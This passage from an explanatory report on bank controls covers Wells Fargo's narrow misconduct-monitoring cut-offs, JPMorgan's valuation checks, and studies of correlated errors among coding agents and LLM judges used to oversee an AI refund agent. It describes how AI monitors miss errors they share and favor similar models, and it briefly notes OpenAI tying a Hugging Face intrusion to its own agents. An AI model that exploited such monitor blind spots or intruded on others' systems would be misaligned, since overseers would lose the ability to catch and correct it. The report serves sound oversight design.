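Under the 2013 rule, an employee could have had nine suspicious accounts in each of the five months, 45 in total, and passed both tests. Even so, the first round of investigations led to about 35 dismissals. Some of the dismissed employees spoke to the *Los Angeles Times*, which published two articles that fall about the pressure to sell. The Community Bank then paused the monitoring. The OCC alleges that it did so to limit dismissals.

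Selection was only the start of the process. Unless an allegation was serious enough to go straight to Corporate Investigations, the department that investigated employee misconduct, the oversight team reviewed it first. If the allegation concerned an unauthorized checking or savings account, the review had three steps:

1. The team calculated how many of the employee's new accounts lacked a customer signature. If the share was below 15% and no customer had complained, it closed the case. Between 15% and 40%, it closed the case but recommended training.
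2. If the share was above 40%, or more than 100 accounts lacked signatures, the team contacted up to five randomly chosen customers who had opened the same type of product.
3. If at least three of them confirmed a problem, the team generally referred the employee to Corporate Investigations.

The requirement in the last step was hard to meet. If an employee had opened one in five accounts without permission, and all five customers answered correctly, the chance that three or more would report a problem would be only about 6%.

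In 2014 the team received 10,964 allegations that it did not have to pass on directly, and it referred 693 of them, or about 6%. The share was almost the same in 2013 (641 of 10,316). The other 94% were not necessarily false, because an allegation could fail at any step without anyone establishing whether the customer had agreed.

### What lay below the cut-off

According to the OCC's notice, about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of simulated funding. The team reviewed only the top 0.01% of them, which was three people a month, or about four according to the OCC's later decision. Raising the share to 0.05% in April 2015 multiplied the number of cases by about five but still left out more than 99.9% of the employees with suspicious activity.

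Some of the suspicious activity may have been innocent, such as when a customer asked for an account, moved money into it and then changed their mind. The bank could not know how often that happened because it investigated so few of the employees involved.

Because the later rules used a percentile, the team also could not tell from its monthly totals whether employees were cheating more. The number selected depended only on how many employees were in the pool, so if all 30,000 had doubled their fake accounts, the team would still have selected three people a month. Under the 2013 rule, more employees would have reached the threshold of 50 suspicious accounts if everyone had cheated more.

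The consulting firm PwC later identified about 1.9 million potentially unauthorized accounts from January 2013 to September 2016, of which just over a million showed signs of simulated funding. The OCC calculated that the bank's proactive monitoring had found roughly 700 employees responsible for about 24,500 accounts with such signs, equal to 2.4% of the number PwC found.

Both numbers are rough. PwC counted accounts that it could not rule out as unauthorized, so its total probably includes some that customers wanted. The OCC had no count of the accounts found by monitoring, so it assumed 35 for each employee. But even if three-quarters of PwC's accounts were legitimate, the monitoring would have found less than 10% of the rest.

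The cut-off also affected what the board learned. In a May 2015 memo to the board's risk committee, the Community Bank and the legal department attributed the misconduct to individual employees, on the grounds that only a small percentage had engaged in "outlier behavior". They didn't explain that outliers were employees above the 99.99% or 99.95% cut-off. That definition would have kept the percentage small however common the misconduct was.

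The same memo mentioned 230 dismissals. A year earlier, Community Bank leaders had told an internal risk committee that they dismissed 1,000 to 2,000 employees a year for sales misconduct. The board later said it learned that the bank had dismissed 5,300 people over five years only when regulators announced a penalty in September 2016, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.

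### Why the business kept the cut-off high

The OCC alleges that senior executives designed the controls to catch only the worst offenders because they did not want to disturb a profitable business. The Community Bank earned about 55% to 60% of the company's profits between 2010 and 2016. Each new case could lead to another dismissal and add to the evidence that the sales goals were unreasonable. Russ Anderson and other executives received incentive pay that depended partly on the bank's financial performance.

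Her own explanation was more practical. The former head of the bank's Financial Crimes Risk Management department testified that he had warned her about the strict thresholds, which in his view controlled the number of employees identified rather than the risk itself. He recalled her answering that a much lower threshold would identify many more employees than the team could reasonably handle.

That is a fair reason for not investigating 30,000 people, since every review team has limited time and has to choose cases. But it doesn't explain why the team learned so little about the employees it left out. It could have contacted customers of a small random sample of these employees and told the board what it found. This would have taken little time, and the findings could have forced the Community Bank to lower the cut-off or change its sales goals.

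Some evidence came from outside the business, partly by accident. In 2013 the bank's chief security officer described how his department had set up a few undercover accounts, none belonging to a real person, to help law enforcement. Within 24 hours, two Community Bank employees had ordered debit cards for the fictitious customers and certified that they had spoken to them. These few accounts cannot show how common the practice was, but they revealed a type of misconduct that the oversight team's searches did not cover.

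### What the second line and internal audit missed

Corporate Risk, the second line, knew about the dismissals by April 2014 at the latest. Before that month's risk committee meeting, Corporate Risk asked Russ Anderson to include more about the current state of sales practices in her presentation. She replied that she would rather do that verbally, because regulators could review the slides. Corporate Risk relied on the business to describe its own problem. It could instead have asked for the cut-off and sampled cases below it.

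Loughlin testified that he realized in the first half of 2015 that the misconduct was systemic. He also said Russ Anderson should have raised it with him more aggressively and challenged the business model more strongly. He may be right, but his criticism also suggests how much he depended on her. Other top executives were deferential too. A former member of the bank's Operating Committee wrote in October 2016 that the committee had not pushed Tolstedt hard enough.

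Internal audit had the independence that Russ Anderson lacked. David Julian, the chief auditor, reported to the board's audit committee and had access to every record and employee in the bank. In October 2012 his department rated the controls over incentive pay in the branch network "effective", its highest rating. In December 2013, the month the Community Bank paused its proactive monitoring, the department gave the same rating to the controls over sales quality and integrity.

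In July 2012 the chief security officer told Julian that reports of sales misconduct were rising and that Russ Anderson was playing down the problem. Julian later testified that a competent auditor would have looked into this, and that he would now give the controls the lowest rating.

The OCC's notice alleges that audit failed to ask basic questions about the controls. The auditors could have asked how many employees fell below the cut-off, or asked the customers behind a few hundred new accounts whether they had wanted them. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) on the auditors concluded that Julian's audit plan did not adequately cover sales misconduct from 2014 to 2016. It also rejected the idea that auditors could monitor the business instead of testing its controls, and found that Paul McLinko had failed to stay independent of the Community Bank, whose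 audits he led.

### The charges and what became of them

An administrative judge heard the three remaining cases and recommended higher penalties than the OCC had first sought. Acting Comptroller Michael Hsu imposed them on 14 January 2025 (OCC, 2025). By the end of the year, the agency had given up most of what it had won in these cases.

| Executive | Sought in 2020 | Imposed in January 2025 | After settlement in 2025 |
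|---|---|---|---|
| Claudia Russ Anderson, group risk officer | $5 million and an industry ban | $10 million and an industry ban | No $10 million penalty and no ban |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $2 million and a cease-and-desist order | $7 million and a cease-and-desist order | $100,000 and a cease-and-desist order |
| Paul McLinko, executive audit director | $500,000 and a cease-and-desist order | $1.5 million and a cease-and-desist order | $50,000 and a cease-and-desist order |

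Russ Anderson argued that the misconduct was confined to "hotspots" such as Los Angeles and parts of New Jersey, Arizona and Texas. She also objected that the OCC had not established how much misconduct there was and that PwC's figures included false positives. The OCC replied that it did not need an exact number. It pointed to testimony from many of the bank's executives and to an internal report that counted about 45,000 customer complaints of possible sales misconduct across the country between January 2014 and September 2015.

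She also argued that misconduct fell between 2013 and 2016 because she had strengthened the controls. But her evidence ended in October 2015, and the OCC cited reports of increases in 2015 and 2016. Even if misconduct had fallen, there would still have been far more of it than the controls were finding.

She argued that she had no power to abolish the sales goals and that her superiors already knew about the problem. The OCC answered that she still had a duty to challenge the goals.

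Russ Anderson did not disclose the cut-off to examiners in 2015. She said that they had never asked about thresholds and that she had discussed the subject with the OCC in 2013. The OCC found that examiners had asked how the bank detected simulated funding, and that a candid answer would have included the cut-off. An examiner or auditor would still do well to ask a team directly how many suspicious cases it leaves out.

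The auditors contested the charges on several procedural and constitutional grounds, including the statute of limitations. Julian also argued that he could not be liable for conduct after June 2015, because he was no longer the bank's chief auditor. The OCC rejected this argument, partly because the bank had continued to pay him.

Julian and McLinko appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington but settled in April 2025 (OCC, 2025). Russ Anderson appealed to the Eighth Circuit, where a brief supported her claim to a jury trial, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Anderson v. OCC*. The OCC defended her penalty in July but agreed in October to drop the fine and the ban, according to Law360's *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC*. Reg Report's *Former Wells banker wins reprieve from order* (2025) describes the resulting consent order as essentially a replacement for the January order.

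The Fifth Circuit had rejected the jury-trial argument in September 2025, in a case about two executives of a failed Texas bank (Orrick, *Fifth Circuit upholds OCC enforcement action*, 2025). But because the Wells Fargo executives settled, no appeals court decided whether the OCC was right about them.

That makes their personal responsibility less certain than the January decisions suggest. It casts less doubt on how the monitoring was designed, because Russ Anderson herself testified that the threshold was 99.99% in 2014 and 99.95% in 2015, and the monthly counts come from exhibits in the case.

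The case also bears on the dispute over whether weak controls predict financial losses. By November 2019 Wells Fargo had refunded customers at least $42.9 million, a small sum for a bank of its size. But it had also agreed to pay $185 million to settle with regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney, and $142 million to settle a class action. One of its former chief executives put the total cost in the tens of billions of dollars. An examiner in 2015 who considered only the fees owed to customers might have thought the problem immaterial. But one notorious case cannot show how often weak controls lead to losses this large.

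### JPMorgan's valuation control group

JPMorgan's loss came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders built a very large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will fail to repay their debts. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

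Such contracts often have no single market price. Dealers quote a price to buy and a higher price to sell, and a bank has to choose a value for its own books. The traders had generally used values near the middle of the range. As losses grew in early 2012, they began choosing values closer to whichever end made the losses look smaller.

A small valuation control group tested these values at the end of each month. It was separate from the traders but, like them, belonged to the Chief Investment Office. It compared the traders' values with other price information and accepted differences within a set tolerance. The bank's management task force reported in January 2013 that the group had not documented its tolerances and had relied on spreadsheets that its managers had not vetted. Later that year, the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the testing was too subjective and that the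 traders had been able to influence it.

A tolerance makes sense for a single contract, because two careful people can value it differently. It can fail for a whole portfolio if the differences all favor the bank. Suppose a trader overvalues each of 1,000 positions by $100,000, and the tolerance for each is $150,000. Every position passes, but the portfolio is overvalued by $100 million. The control group would have to add up the differences, as well as test each one, to notice this.

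The group accepted the traders' values for the end of March 2012 with little change. In July the bank restated its first-quarter results, reducing net income by $459 million, because emails and recorded calls raised doubts that the traders had valued the positions in good faith. Their intent remained in dispute, and in 2017 US prosecutors dropped criminal charges against two of them.

### Selecting the cases and checking them

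Wells Fargo reviewers could often have discovered a fake account by calling the customer, but the cut-off kept nearly all of those accounts out of the review. At JPMorgan, the control group reviewed the positions but was unlikely to recognize a biased value, because its tolerances were wide enough to let one pass and the traders could influence its work.

The two failures needed different remedies. Wells Fargo needed to look at cases below the cut-off. JPMorgan needed to test its positions using prices and tolerances that the traders could not influence, because testing every position again without them would have revealed nothing more.

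A disputes team could make either mistake with its refund agent. If it reviewed only the ten largest credits each month, it would check 0.01% of the agent's 100,000 actions and never see a wrong $40 credit. A better sample would still fail if reviewers relied on the agent's own summary of each case.

If Wells Fargo had moved its oversight team to Corporate Risk but kept the 99.99% cut-off, the team would have selected the same three or four people a month. The move would have helped mainly by giving the decision about the cut-off to someone with less reason to keep it high.

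### Hidden conduct and hidden errors

The comparison with an AI agent has limits, because a determined reviewer at Wells Fargo could have found out about the unauthorized accounts by asking. Employees usually knew when a customer had not agreed to an account, and many of their colleagues knew too. In 2013 the oversight team received 4,261 allegations of sales misconduct from the bank's ethics hotline.

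When an agent makes a mistake, the bank may have no witness to question. If the refund agent misreads a deadline, no colleague is there to notice and call a hotline, and customers may not complain. A bank that relies on complaints to catch what a narrow review misses is therefore taking a bigger risk with an agent than with branch employees.

In other ways an agent is easier to check. It has no job or bonus at stake, so it lacks an employee's reasons for changing a customer's phone number so that the customer can't be reached. The bank can also record every request the agent handles. But the people around the agent still have incentives. The head of disputes may have promised savings that depend on the agent working well, and if she also chooses the threshold for review, she has a reason to set it so that reviewers find few problems.

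A bank can deal with that conflict by having someone else choose the threshold, but that person may share the disputes team's mistaken beliefs about the rules.

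## Experiments on whether separate checkers make the same mistakes

Bank supervisors judge a reviewer's independence largely by whom she reports to and who sets her pay. To statisticians, two reviewers' errors are independent if learning that one reviewer missed an error does not change the probability that the other missed it too. A compliance officer who reports to the chief risk executive and never speaks to the disputes team can still miss the same errors as that team's reviewers.

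### How shared errors reduce the value of a second review

Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 wrong decisions in a month, and the disputes team and compliance both review all of them. Each catches 80% and misses 200. If their misses are independent, compliance also misses 20% of the 200 that the disputes team missed, so 40 wrong decisions get past both.

But some errors are harder to recognize than others. Suppose 500 of the wrong decisions are obvious, such as a credit for ten times the disputed charge, and both reviewers catch all of them. The other 500 depend on a complicated deadline, and each reviewer misses 40% of them. Each still misses 200 errors, but 80 of those are now the same errors (40% of 40% of 500), twice as many as if all the errors were equally hard to recognize. The overlap grows because both reviewers find the same cases difficult, even though neither has influenced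 the other.

The correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses a share p of the errors and the correlation is r, the share that both miss is p² + r × p(1 − p).

| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss, out of 1,000 | Chance that compliance misses an error the disputes team missed |
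|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.25 (the deadline example) | 80 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 104 | 52% |
| 1 | 200 | 100% |

At a correlation of 1, the second review catches none of the errors the first one missed. Citigroup's three approvers came close to this with the Revlon payment, because they all misunderstood the same software. A bank cannot detect the correlation from each reviewer's own record, since each reviewer misses 200 errors at every correlation in the table.

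### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers studied the same question in the 1980s. Some hoped to build very reliable systems through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

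Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same one million inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

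Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Many of these failures came from mistakes that several people made in the difficult parts of the problem. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. One of the resulting programs failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs.

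Working at separate universities did not prevent programmers from making the same mistakes, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Experience did not reliably prevent shared mistakes either, since the student with the most experience of this type of programming wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

### The objections and the reply

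The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, one of the two people who had proposed N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the students had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for different designs. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own programs, and that the programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than the critics had reported in their own experiments. They thought the short specification allowed more variety than the 64-page one in a later experiment by Avizienis's group, which prescribed algorithms as well as results.

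Avizienis's group also reported very few identical faults in its own programs. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can still make two programs fail on the same input, and that the group had published no test of independence. This seems right, and it applies to reviewers too. If a disputes reviewer misreads a deadline and a compliance officer never checks it, both miss the same wrongful refusal through different mistakes.

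The most useful evidence in the dispute came from a separate NASA-led study of 20 programs. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, that team, which included one of their critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli, of a NASA research center, also called the assumption problematic in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

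Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics suggested. They wrote that their result might not extend to other programs and that N-version programming could still improve reliability, though perhaps by less than the theory of independent failures predicts. They also accepted that using students was a weakness of all the university experiments.

### The same experiment with AI coding agents

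In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. The 23 models were fairly recent and included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million inputs.

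At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs had the same geometric error. The specification asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This error appeared in all three programming languages and in tools from several companies.

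Using more than one program still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times, more than half of all individual failures. The worst group still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote cannot correct an error that two of the three programs share.

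### Wrong answers that language models have in common

Compliance is more likely to use a language model to review the agent's cases than to build a second agent. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. A judge might share errors with the agent it reviews or with another judge. Several experiments have measured how often models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, which covered about 350 models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. This measure excludes the agreement that occurs when two good models both answer correctly.

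| Test | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, but buying a model from another company did not guarantee different errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

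The researchers also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to a bank's work. The models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction. The human ratings may explain some of this, since one unusually harsh human score would make every model look too generous. The newest models tested were from 2024.

Kim and colleagues then used some models to grade other models' answers. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong. If compliance used such a judge to review the refund agent, the reported error rate could be too low or too high, depending partly on which model was more accurate.

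*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favor models that resemble them. The researchers first measured how similar the models' mistakes were, adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If the actual figure is 91%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The paper's own measure builds on this calculation and also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give each option.

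Nine judges then marked written answers from a range of models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one example, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

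These results show an association but do not prove that similarity caused the higher scores. The judges were also open-weight models from 2024, which are old for this field.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. Kim's team found the same pattern, so newer models' mistakes will not necessarily be less alike. But more capable models also make fewer mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 5% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both will miss the same 31 or so errors in every 1,000. Two independent reviewers that each miss 20% would both miss about 40. The danger is that a bank assumes the first pair is independent and expects both to miss only two or three.

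### How much a panel of judges is worth

A bank could try to solve the problem by adding judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

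The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula, k / (1 + (k − 1) × r), converts k judges with an average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent judges. For this panel of nine, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Two judges with this correlation would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli found similar correlations in two other sets of questions, where the best judge beat the panel.

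The task may exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes, because people often disagree about such sentences. If the models read an ambiguous sentence in a reasonable way that most annotators rejected, the experiment counts that as a shared error. A refund decision often has a clearer answer in the card records.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average correlation. The ten judges in its main test had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, the difference looked statistically significant only because the calculation ignored the judges' shared errors.

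Using a different kind of software as a checker may not do much to prevent shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a separate class of automated judges. It reports that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when told to watch for the literal reading that its vendor had warned about. The comparison covered only two decision models, so it is weak evidence about the whole class.

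### Whether to use a second model

A bank choosing a model for compliance testing must decide whether to use the agent's own model again or a different one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested a similar choice by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two older Gemini models then looked for the errors.

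Two separate reviews by the original model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by the original model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The gain appears to be more than chance, but its cause is uncertain. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The cheapest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

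Reviews by the same model in a new session scored only slightly higher than reviews in the session that had produced the work, and the difference was not statistically significant.

This evidence is weaker than that from the larger experiments. Song worked alone, and the records for the original model are transcriptions without the raw output, so nobody can fully verify them. The experiment suggests that a second model is worth trying if it is capable, though the mixed pair still missed more than 40% of the errors.

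### When a reviewer sees the agent's answer first

Compliance officers may also repeat the agent's errors because they see its decision before making their own. If the screen shows "refused, deadline passed", an officer may confirm that the date is past the deadline but not check whether the agent applied the right deadline. Her review then depends on the agent's reasoning even though she works in a separate department.

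Song describes a pilot in which models reviewed work in sequence. The later models could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them. This result comes from one of Song's own preprints, which had not been peer-reviewed, and a model's tendency to agree is poor evidence of how bank employees behave.

A bank could measure the effect on its own staff with 200 closed cases, including 40 that the agent had decided wrongly. It would randomly assign reviewers to see the files either with or without the agent's decisions. If reviewers who saw the decisions recognized 20 of the 40 errors on average and the others recognized 30, showing the decisions would have reduced the share of errors recognized from 75% to 50%, provided enough reviewers took part to rule out chance.

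Reperformance avoids this source of error but takes longer, so compliance might use it for only part of its sample.

### What this means for compliance testing

If compliance tests refunds with the same model and prompt as the disputes team, it should expect to miss many of the same errors. The model's answers vary somewhat between runs, so a second run may catch a few more. But if the prompt gives the wrong deadline, the model will apply it in every run. The audit committee could then learn very little from agreement between the two lines about whether the refunds were right. The shared mistakes would also distort any estimate of missed errors based on comparing the two reviews.

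Replacing the model but keeping the disputes team's checklist removes only part of the risk of shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson acknowledged a similar limit in their experiment. They judged the 27 programs against another program, so they would have missed an error common to all 28. Compliance would likewise miss errors in the disputes team's procedures if it took the correct answers from them. It could instead work out the deadline from the card network's rules and the dates from the original card records.

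People outside the bank may also have evidence that its own reviewers lack. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, on July 16 Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems, and four days later OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. The organization that runs an agent can therefore be slower to recognize a problem than the people the problem affects.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions, short sentences, résumés and computer programs, not bank refunds, so it is uncertain how strongly errors would correlate in a bank. A bank's reviewers might share fewer mistakes if they have access to account records, and more if they have the same training and procedures.

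A bank can test whether two lines of defense make the same mistakes by giving both the same cases, with correct answers that come from neither line. Suppose the set contains 200 wrong decisions and each line misses 40 of them. If their errors were independent, both lines would miss about eight of the same decisions. If they miss 25 of the same decisions, the correlation between their errors is about 0.53, and compliance probably needs different evidence or a different method more than a larger team.

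## What a sample can and cannot detect

If a bank reviews 3,000 of its refund agent's 100,000 monthly actions, it can miss an error because the sample leaves it out or because the reviewer mistakes it for a correct action. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, treats these as separate risks in *AS 2315*, its standard on audit sampling. Sampling risk is the risk that a sample differs from the whole population, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk includes an auditor's failure to recognize an error in a document she examines, which can happen even if she examines every item.

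### The chance of finding at least one error

Let p be the share of actions that contain a particular error, s the reviewer's sensitivity to it, and n the number of actions she reviews. The chance that she finds at least one error follows in four steps:

1. A randomly chosen action contains the error with probability p, and the reviewer recognizes it with probability s. One draw therefore reveals an error with probability ps.
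2. One draw reveals nothing with probability 1 − ps.
3. All n draws reveal nothing with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ.
4. At least one draw reveals an error with probability 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

Veterinary researchers use the same formula to show that a region's cattle are free of a disease, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. In their version, s is the sensitivity of a laboratory test.

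Suppose the refund agent misapplies one deadline and wrongly refuses 100 valid claims a month, or 0.1% of its actions. The disputes team reviews 3,000 random actions a month, and compliance reviews 300.

| Sample | Sensitivity | Calculation | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes team, 3,000 actions | 1 | 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ | 95% |
| Disputes team, 3,000 actions | 0.5 | 1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰ | 78% |
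| Disputes team, 3,000 actions | 0 | 1 − 1³⁰⁰⁰ | 0% |
| Compliance, 300 actions in one month | 0.8 | 1 − 0.9992³⁰⁰ | 21% |
| Compliance, 3,600 actions over a year | 0.8 | 1 − 0.9992³⁶⁰⁰ | 94% |
| Compliance, 300 actions from a known group of 5,000 that contains all 100 errors | 0.8 | 1 − 0.984³⁰⁰ | 99% |

If the disputes team misunderstands the deadline in the same way as the agent, its sensitivity is zero and it will never find the error, even though its sample is ten times as large as compliance's. Compliance will probably find the error, but its chance of having done so passes 50% only in the third month, by which time the agent has refused about 300 valid claims.

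In the last row, all the errors are among 5,000 claims that arrived close to the deadline, so the error rate in that group is 2% instead of 0.1%. A sample drawn only from that group is more likely to include an error, but compliance would already need to suspect that deadlines were the problem.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that reviewers choose each action at random from all 100,000, that the error rate stays the same all year, and that someone investigates each apparent error so that false alarms do not count as findings. It also allows the same action to be drawn twice. The exact method for samples without repeats, which *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection* sets out for imperfect tests, raises the 95% only to 95.3% and the 99.2% in the last row to about 99.3%.

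Choosing actions in batches can make a sample less informative than choosing the same number independently. If compliance picks ten days and reviews 30 actions from each, actions from the same day may resemble each other, perhaps because the agent was running the same version. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a correction for this, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of actions per batch and ρ measures how similar actions in a batch are. The sample size is divided by this correction. With 30 actions per day and a ρ of 0.05, the correction is 2.45, so the 300 actions provide about as much information as 122 independent ones.

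A sensitivity of 0.8 may be too high. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found that software inspections detected a median of 30% of defects, with a range of 8.5% to 92.7%. Reviewing a refund is a different and probably easier task, but if compliance recognized only 30% of the wrongful refusals, its chance of finding any would fall to about 9% in a month and 66% over a year.

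An average sensitivity can also hide a type of error that compliance never recognizes. The 94% figure assumes that compliance has an 80% chance of recognizing the deadline error each time it sees one. If compliance instead always recognizes four out of five types of error and never recognizes the fifth, its average sensitivity is still 0.8, and its chance of finding an error of a randomly chosen type in one month is still about 21%. But over a year that chance is only 78%, and it can never exceed 80%, no matter how long compliance keeps sampling.

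### What a clean sample means

The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for bank examiners, gives a formula for how many cases reviewers must check, without finding an error, to conclude that the error rate is below a given limit. The formula is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), where n is the number of cases, C is the confidence level and p is the limit, called the tolerance rate. For 95% confidence and a tolerance rate of 1%, n is 299. If Compliance finds no errors in its sample of 300, the sample is therefore just large enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below 1%.

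That still allows almost 1,000 wrong actions a month. In the OCC's method, the sample size doesn't depend on the population size, so the same 299 cases would be enough for a clerk who handles 2,000 requests, where a 1% error rate means only 20 errors. The handbook's table has no rate below 1%. For ruling out 0.1%, the formula gives 2,995 cases, so the disputes team needs a sample of about 3,000.

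The OCC's formula leaves out reviewer sensitivity, so it treats the examiner as certain to recognize any error she sees. If she might not, a clean sample limits only ps, the rate of errors she would have recognized. A convenient approximation, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at 3/n with 95% confidence. For the disputes team's 3,000 cases, that is 0.1%. Dividing by s gives the limit on the actual error rate:

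| Sensitivity | Errors a month that a clean sample of 3,000 cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 100 |
| 0.5 | Up to 200 |
| 0.1 | Up to 1,000 |
| 0 | Any number |

The PCAOB is more optimistic about this problem. In the version of its standard in force until 15 December 2026, it states that auditors can reduce nonsampling risk to a negligible level through adequate planning and supervision. This seems reasonable for carelessness, because a supervisor can notice a reviewer rushing, but less reasonable for a mistaken belief that the supervisor shares.

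Even with good reviewers, a clean sample may not justify much reassurance. Meletis and colleagues distinguish the chance that a test program finds a disease from the chance that the disease is absent when the program finds nothing. The second chance also depends on how likely the disease seemed before testing. If compliance thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has the deadline fault, one clean sample of 300 should lower that only to 44%. A clean sample of 3,000, checked by reviewers certain to recognize the error, would lower it to about 5%.

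Finding one error in a sample does not prove that the error rate is above the chosen threshold. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* gives the same warning about a single positive result. One wrongful refusal in 3,000 cases could easily occur even if the true error rate is below 0.1%. The bank should still investigate it, because the same fault may have affected other customers.

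### Errors that are missing from the list

The calculations so far assume that reviewers sample from all the agent's actions, but the list they sample from may leave some out. The PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling recorded ones. To look for sales that a company failed to record, she should start from the shipping documents instead.

The agent's own log is the easiest list to sample from, but it can leave out requests the agent overlooked. A customer might dispute a charge and ask for a late fee refund in the same message. If the agent decides the dispute correctly but overlooks the fee, its log contains one correct decision and no record of the fee request. Reviewers could find the omission only by starting from the customer's message.

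Using the agent's judgment to shorten the list is also risky. If it labels 90,000 of its actions low-risk, the disputes team might sample only the other 10,000. But an agent that has a deadline wrong may label all 100 of the resulting refusals low-risk, because the same error makes them appear correct. The OCC suggests a better approach to the similar problem of finding bad loans that a bank has failed to classify as such. Examiners can sample from all the loans the bank has *not* classified.

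Other records cover different errors:

| Frame | Errors it can contain | Errors it omits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | Wrong decisions that the agent recorded | Requests it overlooked and actions it failed to record |
| Ledger credits | Wrong payments, including any missing from the log | Wrongful refusals and overlooked requests |
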